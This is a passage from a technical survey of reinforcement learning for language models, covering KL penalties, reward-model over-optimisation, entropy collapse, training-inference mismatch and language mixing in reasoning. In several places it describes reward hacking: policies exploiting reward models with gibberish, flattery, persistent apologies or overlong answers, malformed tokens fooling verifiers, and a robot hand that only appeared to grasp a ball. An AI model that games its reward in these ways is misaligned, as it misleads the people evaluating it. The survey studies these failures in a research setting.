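Because $r(x)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

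The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The new probability of each text is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

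The title's Bayesian reading treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. A text with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, but a very improbable text can become a likely output if its reward is high enough or $\beta$ is low enough.

Suppose a fluent answer has a reference probability of about 1 and a reward of 1, while a nonsense string has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 3. At the optimum, the ratio of nonsense to fluent answers is $10^{-6}\times e^{2/\beta}$.

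| β | Nonsense strings per fluent answer | Share of nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.2% |
| 0.145 | about 1 | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 485 | 99.8% |

Moving all the probability to the nonsense string would gain 2 points of reward and add a divergence of $\log 10^6$, or 13.8. The penalty for that divergence is 6.9 points at $\beta=0.5$, which outweighs the gain, but 1.4 points at $\beta=0.1$, which does not. A fairly small change in $\beta$ can therefore shift the optimal policy from almost never producing the string to almost always producing it. The safe range of $\beta$ depends on how much the reward model overrates nonsense, which developers do not know in advance.

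The penalty also deters some kinds of gibberish more than others. A policy that always wrote the same text would have a divergence equal to that text's negative log-probability under the reference model. At the perplexities that Holtzman and colleagues measured, this is about 500 for 200 tokens of human writing but only about 80 for 200 tokens of greedy output, most of which ended in loops. Collapsing onto a loop therefore incurs among the smallest penalties of collapsing onto any single text. The penalty can still be enough to deter loops, and it nearly eliminated the "camping" loops in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game.

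### How true quality rises and falls

The formula gives the end point of training but not the quality of the text along the way. Measuring that quality would take a great many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-weight "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and could check the gold score at every stage.

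They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

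In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already used. But they chose the formulas by trial, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

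With reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.4, the gold score would peak at 1.8 when the divergence was about 20, and return to its starting level when the divergence reached about 148. Whatever the constants, the score returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. Since the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, the formula implies that this would happen after about 2.7 times as many updates as it takes to reach the peak.

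Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and proxies fitted to more comparisons were also more robust to optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. (Zhang and colleagues cite this work as finding that over-optimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more data, but its results show the opposite.) A policy five times as large started with a higher score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

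Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Replies that score 4 points above average are then 2 points better than average, on average, and those that score 8 above are 4 points better. A higher score therefore still means a better reply on average. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the text changes. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be the proxy's failure on text unlike its training data, for example when it has learned that longer answers are better and the answers have become far too long.

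The result is limited because the gold scores come from a model rather than a person. Like the proxies, the gold model is built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues note that related reward models may make correlated errors. If both models gave gibberish a high score, the experiment would count it as an improvement. The curves measure scores and do not show at what point, if any, the replies became unreadable.

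### Later work on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how over-optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. A developer would need such a law to decide how many comparisons to buy.

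Other researchers try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues refit it during training, giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the policy's current replies. This needs no new labels, but if no comparison involves anything like the gibberish, there is nothing to give more weight to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the policy's internal states, which differed between normal and over-optimised replies.

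Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current output addresses the gap directly. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With the constants used above, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.8 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

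### Whether the penalty also blocks useful change

The penalty depends only on how probable a text is under the reference model. In the worked example, a brilliant and unusual proof with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 3 would end up with the same probability as the nonsense string, and at $\beta=0.5$ the policy would almost never write it.

In Korbak and Dymetman's experiments, GPT-2 used the word "WikiLeaks" in about one text in 100,000, so a policy that always used it would need a divergence of about 11.5. The KL-penalised run had a target divergence of 6, and only 68% of its texts contained the word. REINFORCE alone reached 100%, but with a divergence of 117 and much more repetition. Some of the shortfall under the penalty was unavoidable, because no policy can produce a rare word every time without diverging far from the reference model.

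A commenter raised the objection when Korbak published *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online version of the theoretical paper. The commenter called staying close to the original model "more of a hack" and argued that developers should work out what they want and reward that, for example by rewarding variety if they want varied answers. Another commenter replied that people may never be able to give good enough feedback on some complex tasks, and that staying close to existing text then limits the damage from bad feedback. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ mainly over how good rewards can become.

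Gao and colleagues' results give the objection some support. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty, so the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. They turned it off for most of their experiments, but warn that their finding about the penalty may be sensitive to the settings. A commenter on Korbak's post added that a well-tuned PPO can do without the penalty, because its limit on each update already slows the policy down. A slower policy is easier to stop in time, but the limit does not give it a safe policy to converge to, as $\pi^*$ can be.

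The strength of the penalty should therefore depend on the scorer. When a program checks a numerical answer, an improbable text with a high reward is probably a correct solution that the reference model would rarely have found, and suppressing it is a loss. When a learned model assigns the score, the same combination is more likely to be a scoring error. This is a good reason to weaken the penalty in RLVR, but only if the checker is a program. Some RLVR systems use a language model to compare answers, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which empty characters or malformed tokens exposed flaws in such verifiers.

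### Fluent answers that win unfairly

Many replies that exploit a reward model are readable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until the run collapsed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a bias towards long answers, and Zhang and colleagues cite several papers on reward models that favour flattery or answers that merely appear correct.

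Long or flattering replies often score highly for a different reason than gibberish does. People would reject "BrowserAnimationModule" as a bedtime story, so a reward model that scores it highly is failing to predict their choices. A reward model that favours long or flattering replies may be predicting those choices correctly, because users prefer longer replies in many comparisons and a false answer can persuade people. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiment leaves out errors in human judgement like this one, because it treats the gold model's labels as the truth.

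A KL penalty is also less effective against fluent errors, because they are already fairly likely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer a probability of 0.95 and a flattering one 0.05, and the reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 2. At $\beta=0.2$, the flattering answer's probability rises to 89%, whereas the nonsense string's reached only 2.2%. At $\beta=0.5$, the flattering answer's probability still rises to 28%.

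Better data help more with gibberish than with flattery. Zhang and colleagues propose adding optimised gibberish to the reward model's training data, and people could label such text reliably at a glance. More comparisons from the same people would not remove a preference for flattery that they share.

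## Reinforcement learning runs that collapse

Reinforcement learning updates can ruin a policy even if the scorer never rewards gibberish. Two opposite failures are common. In entropy collapse, the policy narrows until its samples are nearly identical and it can learn nothing more from them. In entropy explosion, the policy's next-token probabilities spread out until sampling produces garbled text. Either can end in training collapse, a sudden and lasting loss of performance.

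### How early winners take over

Suppose a policy solves a problem by one correct method with probability 0.6 and by another with probability 0.3, and makes a mistake with probability 0.1. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the first more often because it is more common. In a group of four sampled responses, the second method is missing 24% of the time and the first only 3%. If a group contains the first method and a mistake but not the second method, the update reinforces only the first. Once the second method's probability falls to 0.1, it is missing from 66% of groups.

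The effect on entropy depends on which tokens an update favours. If a small update changes the raw score of each token $v$ by $\Delta z_v$, the entropy at that position changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\bigr)$$

When the tokens that gain are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the earlier example, "yes", "no" and "maybe" had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the score of "yes" by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.03, while raising the score of "maybe" by the same amount increases it by about 0.015. A policy that often succeeds mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, so its entropy tends to fall. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this tendency in training on mathematics problems and attributes it to the suppression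 of incorrect reasoning.

The fall matters most for algorithms that compare responses with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used one, samples $G$ responses to each prompt and computes the advantage of response $i$ from their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. If all four rewards are 1, or all four are 0, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Software typically adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages come out as zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

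Two policies with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much more they can learn. If a policy has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and eight responses are sampled per problem, more than 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. Another policy might always give the same answer to a given problem and be right on half the problems. The rewards within each of its groups are identical, so learning stops with half the problems unsolved.

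Groups in which every response is correct are more plausibly a result of entropy collapse than its cause, because a group that produces no update cannot narrow the policy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes them as the cause.

Entropy collapse limits what a policy can still learn, but it does not on its own turn good text into gibberish. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Across the methods compared, higher entropy did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

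### Giving unlikely tokens more room

One remedy changes the limit on each update. GRPO, like PPO, compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The objective for a token is the smaller of $r_t\hat A_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,\hat A_t$. Clipping replaces a ratio $r_t$ outside the range with the nearest limit, so a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has grown by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$. This upper limit restrains only the less likely tokens. If it is 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible.

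*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, sets the upper and lower limits separately so that developers can raise only the upper one. If a useful token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises by the maximum allowed in each of ten successive batches, it reaches 0.06 with a limit of 1.2 and 0.12 with a limit of 1.28. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, found that raising the upper limit helped to retain entropy.

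*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that entropy rose when only the upper limit was removed and fell when only the lower one was. The lower limit probably helps maintain entropy because it stops an update from making an unlikely token even less likely. Most of the probability such a token loses goes to the token that is already most likely, as in the squeezing effect.

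DAPO also discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the batch informative but requires extra generation. If 80% of groups have identical rewards, the system has to sample five times as many prompts. Discarding these prompts also means that a collapsed policy gets no training on the problems it always gets wrong. According to *KTAE* (2025), DAPO's penalty on overlong responses is meant to keep the policy out of repetition loops.

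Cui, Zhang and colleagues took a more selective approach in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Their methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the few tokens with both unusually high log-probability and unusually high advantage, which reduce entropy most according to the covariance formula. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, while KL-Cov keeps them but adds a KL penalty, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the published settings for Clip-Cov affect 2 in 10,000 tokens, and *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives the same share for KL-Cov.

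Results with Clip-Cov vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, reports that Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 after earlier attempts had failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov gave the best average accuracy of any method on a 3-billion-weight model, but the run on a 7-billion-weight model collapsed. That run's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Over the same period, responses grew to the length limit, and the share containing a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

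Training did not recover because, when nearly every response fails, nearly every group has identical rewards, which leaves no advantages to learn from and no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. This does not explain why the decline started.

### Two probabilities for one token

In a training-inference mismatch, the generation software and the training software compute different probabilities for the same token, even though both load the same weights. The updates therefore use incorrect probabilities, unlike those described so far.

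The differences begin with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Generation software and training software add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly, and the differences can grow as they pass through the network's layers.

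*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) includes an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the generation software gave the highest probability to "that". The training software, with the same weights, gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

The importance ratio measures the disagreement over a whole response of $T$ tokens:

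$$\rho(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the two programs assign the response the same probability. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher than the other program's for every token, the ratio is $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7, after 1,000 tokens and about 3,600 after 8,192. Errors in random directions mostly cancel. If each token's probability is 0.1% too high or too low at random, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is typically within about 3% of 1. The ratio for a long response is therefore most likely to be far from 1 when the errors are consistently in the same direction, or when a few tokens have very large errors.

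Multiplying each response's update by its importance ratio would correct the mismatch on average. But a few very large ratios can dominate the batch, so developers usually apply the ratio token by token and limit it. Truncation replaces any ratio above a cap with the cap, while masking drops the token. Both reduce the noise but make the correction inexact.

In many systems, PPO's clipping cannot correct for differences between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities, because the trainer recalculates each token's original probability instead of using the sampler's value. The ratio $r_t$ then compares the trainer's current probability with its own earlier one, so it starts at exactly 1 for every token, however much the trainer's and sampler's probabilities differ.

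### Garbled tokens in LongCat-Next

*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that mismatch led to an entropy explosion while training a text, image and sound model at the Chinese company Meituan. Reinforcement learning on image-understanding tasks raised both entropy and mismatch, and the policy began to produce garbled tokens. Training on responses that contained these tokens made them more common in later responses.

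The problem often came from a few tokens in a sequence, or even one. The sampler could give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01, even though the two programs differed by only about 0.001 on the average remaining token. The token then appears in the training data about forty times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply. It also gets a large increase in its raw score when the response earns a positive advantage, because the gradient on that score is proportional to one minus the token's probability in the trainer. That factor is 0.99 at a probability of 0.01, but would be 0.6 if the trainer also gave the token 0.4.

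Truncation and masking only delayed the explosion by a few training steps. This may be because the update can still give nearly full weight to the tokens that follow a garbled one. If the garbled token has a probability of 0.01 in the trainer and 0.4 in the sampler, its ratio is 0.025, so weighting by the ratio already removes most of its own effect. But the later tokens can have ratios close to 1, even if the garbled token has thrown the rest of the response off course.

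Averaging over the sequence can hide the problem as well. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest have 1, the geometric mean is 0.996. The LongCat team therefore discarded any response in which the two programs' probabilities for a single token differed by more than a fixed amount. They also discarded responses whose entropy was far above the batch average. They report that these filters kept the noisy data out of training and that the reward then rose steadily.

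In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised the score on ChartQA, a chart-reading test, from 88.6 to 92.1. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filters.

### Whether mismatch is enough to cause collapse

In LongCat-Next, entropy, mismatch and gradient size rose together, so the mismatch could have been a symptom of some other failure. The VeXact study tested this by removing the mismatch. The researchers built VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM, a standard generator, in otherwise identical runs.

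Two Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics with REINFORCE, which makes one update from each batch. One was a dense model with 1.7 billion weights, in which every token passes through the whole network. The other was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model improved for 280 steps and then deteriorated. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run remained stable and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534.

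The researchers then trained the dense model with GRPO. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and the usual recalculated probabilities, the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds, and it was more stable than training with vLLM in a run on different data.

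Passing the sampler's own probabilities to the trainer prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The researchers argue that the update improves the trainer's version of the policy but may not improve the sampler's. They checked the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After an update, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

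This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse, at least in mathematics, the only domain these experiments covered. The study measures the collapse in rewards and does not show whether the text became unreadable. LongCat-Next links mismatch to garbled output more directly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, describe mismatch as an optimisation problem rather than a fixed rounding error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the smaller model collapsed around step 300, just as its mismatch began to rise. A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low with the same software and number format. They hypothesise that large updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

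A lower learning rate should also reduce the harm from noise in general. Under a standard smoothness assumption, the expected progress from a small update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from noise is proportional to the square of the rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth reduces progress per step to about a tenth and the harm to a hundredth. But a low rate from the beginning wastes time while training is still stable, so Zhang, Li and colleagues lower it later. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the response length. In both models, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, which raises this upper limit by a factor of 9 to 16, though the actual error may grow less.

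Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump in length. For the 4-billion-weight model, whose jump came at step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. For the larger model, whose jump came at step 90, an interval of 160 worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on tests of three intervals on each of two related models, so it may not hold elsewhere.

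The two accounts are compatible, because rounding differences can start the instability and large updates can make their effects worse. The accounts differ mainly on whether exact agreement between the programs is enough to prevent collapse. The VeXact runs suggest that it is, but they used different models and settings from *Beyond Precision*. A direct test would repeat the 4-billion-weight run with VeXact and the higher learning rate. If the run still collapsed after step 300, something other than mismatch would have to be responsible.

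### Where the largest disagreements arise

In *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement between the training and inference programs before any reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, a mixture-of-experts model, with the dense Qwen1.5-14B-Chat at 6,000 positions each. They recorded the difference in log-probability between the two programs for tokens that both ranked among the 256 most probable.

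| Measure | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Differences larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

A mixture-of-experts model has an extra source of error because each expert is either chosen or not. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and every later layer then receives different input. In this model, the two programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers on average. At positions where they disagreed in at least seven layers, the standard deviation of the differences was 0.457.

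It was still 0.240 where they agreed in every layer, three times the figure for the dense model. Some of this may come from disagreements about earlier tokens, whose effect the measurements could not isolate. Yu and colleagues therefore call disagreement over experts a major amplifier of mismatch rather than its only source. The VeXact study supports the view that there are other sources, since its dense model also collapsed.

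They also found that an ordinary importance ratio is a poor measure of how badly the programs disagree. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$, the ratio is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the trainer's odds for the token divided by the sampler's. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3. A token with $p=0.1$ then has a ratio of 2.8, and one with $p=0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 reduces the weight of the unlikely token and ignores the likely one, although the programs disagree equally about the odds of both. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which amounts to a single limit on $e^{\varepsilon}$. With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the caps for these tokens are 3.07 and 1.023, so neither is reduced. They call the method calibrated importance sampling, or CIS.

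### Remedies that prevent collapse and remedies that delay it

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with ten ways of handling mismatch, including no correction. CIS had the highest average on five mathematics tests for every model. On Qwen1.5-MoE it averaged 34.8%, compared with 31.0% without correction and 28.9% before reinforcement learning. IcePop, which masks tokens with ratios outside a fixed range, averaged 34.2%. The uncorrected run still beat the original model on average, so this experiment is better evidence about the quality of training than about preventing collapse.

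It also shows that a badly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch. With a fixed cap of 1.13, the average fell to 8.9%, even though the cap affected about the same share of tokens as CIS. When Yu and colleagues also raised very small weights, the average fell to 6.0%. A token like the one in LongCat-Next, with a probability of 0.01 in the trainer and 0.4 in the sampler, has a weight of 0.025, which that rule would raise to about 0.5.

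More precise arithmetic is another option. Many systems use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.001, so rounding errors are smaller. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) proposed switching to FP16. But Zhang, Li and colleagues found that an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had, and Yu and colleagues found that FP16 left the average for Qwen1.5-MoE unchanged at 31.0%.

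| Remedy | Favourable result | Unfavourable result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating token ratios | Prevented collapse in Qwen3-4B-Base (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Only delayed the explosion in *LongCat-Next* |
| Masking tokens with extreme ratios | IcePop raised average accuracy (Yu and colleagues) | A simpler mask failed to prevent collapse in Qwen3-4B-Base (Zhang, Li and colleagues) |
| Truncating ratios and rejecting mismatched responses | Closely followed the exact generator (VeXact study) | Thresholds are hard to choose without an exact run for comparison |
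| Rejecting responses with one extreme token | Kept noisy data out of training (*LongCat-Next*) | Discards the whole response |
| FP16 arithmetic | Smaller rounding errors | Qwen3-4B-Base still collapsed (Zhang, Li and colleagues) |
| Lowering the learning rate during training | Stabilised two Qwen3 models (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Only delayed collapse when the decay was too slow |
| Exact agreement between programs | Prevented collapse in both Qwen3 models (VeXact study) | Gives up some generation speed |

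The results for truncation conflict, but the runs differed in their models, tasks and lengths. If a test stops early, a method that only delays collapse can also appear to prevent it. In the VeXact study, the GRPO run with recalculated probabilities was partly recovering after step 650, and a test that ended at step 1,500 would have missed its final collapse.

Combining remedies makes sense because they act at different points. Exact agreement removes the error at its source, ratio corrections limit how much each bad token or response contributes, and a lower learning rate limits the effect of any remaining error. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that truncation alone prevented collapse, and that adding their learning-rate schedule raised accuracy further and reduced spikes in the mismatch.

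## Unreadable reasoning before correct answers

A reasoning model's chain of thought sometimes becomes hard or impossible to read, yet the model then gives a correct answer in ordinary prose. The reward therefore stays high, whereas in training collapse it falls along with the quality of the text.

### A reward for the answer alone

In RLVR, a program checks the final answer $y$ and ignores the chain of thought $z$ before it. For a question $x$, Sullivan and Koller write the probability of an answer as a sum over every chain of thought the model might produce:

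$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

When $y$ is the correct answer, this is also the expected reward. The wording of $z$ matters only through the last factor, the chance of answering correctly after it. If a garbled derivation leads to the right answer slightly more often than a clear one, training favours the garbled one. The reward restricts the chain of thought to text the model can use, whether or not a person can read it. As in other policy-gradient training, an update can also reinforce a stray word that happened to appear in a correct response.

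### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this problem in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the pretraining data.

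The objective included a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty could slow drift within each of the run's 26 stretches of 400 steps, but it did not keep the policy's language close to the original.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

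$$R_{\mathrm{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The language consistency reward can have a large effect when all the answers in a group are correct, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four correct responses have consistency scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.96, and are otherwise equal. The last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer among three right ones would get. When some answers are wrong, the difference in correctness usually outweighs a difference of 0.04 in consistency. The reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so a chain of shuffled English words would get the maximum score.

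DeepSeek reports that the language-consistency reward slightly reduces performance, based on an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas it gradually declined without the reward. With the reward, the model's scores were comparable on the mathematics test and slightly lower on the coding test. A slight loss on one of two tests is weak evidence that enforcing one language harms reasoning in general, though later papers cite it for that claim.

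### Whether mixing languages helps

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, investigated which training stage introduces the mixing. They gave related models Chinese and English versions of the MATH500 problems and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas. The table gives the results for the Chinese versions.

| Model | Training stage | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
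|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and feedback | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 0.38% |

On the English versions, none of these models switched in more than 1% of problems. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage. The Qwen results support this, but the DeepSeek results are less clear. R1-Zero, which had no consistency reward, switched less often than R1, which had one. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, and Li and colleagues suggest that their own use of greedy decoding may explain the difference. They also examined checkpoints from another RLVR run, in which mixing increased with training. In that run, mixed-language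 responses scored better than single-language responses to the same prompt, so GRPO reinforced them.

A bilingual reader can follow much of this mixed-language text. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing counts as language drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation.

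To test whether switching to English helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, perhaps because the model had seen most such problems in Chinese. The loss on MATH500 may overstate the value of English. The model often switches for set phrases such as "Final Answer", and blocking a habitual phrase can disrupt the text around it even if the language doesn't affect the reasoning.

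In a further test, a small classifier learned to predict from the model's internal state whether a language switch would help. Using it to guide decoding raised accuracy by 2.92 points, which suggests that at least some switches are useful. But *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

The direction of the switching is more consistent. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated pretraining, and accuracy drops severely in languages with little training data. This fits the results for QwQ-32B-Preview, which often switched from Chinese to English but hardly ever from English to Chinese.

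### A result that depended on the hosting provider

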